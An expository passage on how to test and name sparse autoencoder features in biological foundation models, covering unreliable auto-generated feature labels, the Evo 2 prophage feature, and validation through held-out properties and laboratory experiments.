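A language model can write a description for every feature, whether or not the feature has a clear meaning. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) uses an SAE in which GPT-5 agents described all 16,384 features in biological terms, whereas only 13.7% of features earned a label in *RumiFold*. The models and the rules differ, but much of the gap is probably because it is easier to write a description than to pass a test on unseen proteins.

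*Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which studies a model of protein structure, warns that a feature's description can sound coherent but be verifiably false. For example, it may attribute the feature to a motif at one end of the protein chain when the feature is also active at the other end. To catch such errors, the paper turns each label into a prediction that could fail. It also separates whether a feature is interpretable from how well a language model describes it.

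A feature's name can also mislead when it is roughly right. Goodfire, an interpretability company, and the Arc Institute trained an SAE on Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences. One feature became known as a detector of prophages, which are viral genomes embedded in bacterial DNA. *LAMBDA*, an independent benchmark, tested it on a new set of genomes. In some it was active exactly where the prophages were, but in others it was noisy or active elsewhere. Its average correlation with the correct answer was 0.636, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, compared with 0.680 for a classifier trained on Evo 2's activations. The feature carries information about prophages, but a biologist who relied on the name would have trusted it in genomes where it fails.

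A new concept is also hard to name. Schut and colleagues argue that a description in ordinary language will inevitably resemble known ideas, and that a truly new concept may need a new term. If they had called the bishop manoeuvre "provoking a weakness", most players would have thought they already knew it and might have missed what was unusual about the plan.

### Testing a concept before anyone can name it

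The chess study avoided this problem by using puzzles instead of a description. A set of prototypes defines the concept well enough for someone to learn from half of them and be tested on the other half. The researchers published the prototypes from the grandmaster study, so other players can repeat the test without having to agree on a name for the concept.

Biologists could treat an unmatched feature in the same way. Adams and colleagues (2025), in *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, suggest that features which predict a protein's properties but have no known function may play a part in unknown mechanisms. Biologists can use such a feature to make predictions even if it has no name, because it divides proteins into those where it is active and those where it is not. They can then test the feature by checking whether the two groups differ in a property that nobody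 used to choose it, such as stability at high temperature.

*Towards scientific discovery with dictionary learning* applies a similar idea to microscope images of cells, for which people have few established visual concepts. The researchers checked features against facts about how each cell was produced, such as which gene had been altered. A feature that picks out cells with one altered gene is known to be associated with that alteration, even if no biologist can yet say what looks different about those cells.

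Interventions are a stronger test, but it matters whether the researcher intervenes on the model or on real cells. In *Dissecting and Steering Cell Identity in a Single-Cell Foundation Model*, amplifying a feature labelled "viral defence" changed the model's predicted gene activity in one direction, and suppressing it had the opposite effect. This shows that the model uses the feature, but not that real cells work that way, because the model's predictions could be wrong. A scientist therefore needs evidence that the model is accurate about cells as well as an explanation that is faithful to the model.

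The other half requires an experiment on the cells or proteins. If an unnamed feature is active on three amino acids in an enzyme, a laboratory could change those three, separately change three others that evolution has preserved equally well, and compare how much activity the enzyme loses in each case. If changing the feature's positions causes a greater loss across many enzymes, biologists have learned something about those positions, and they can look for an explanation and a name afterwards.
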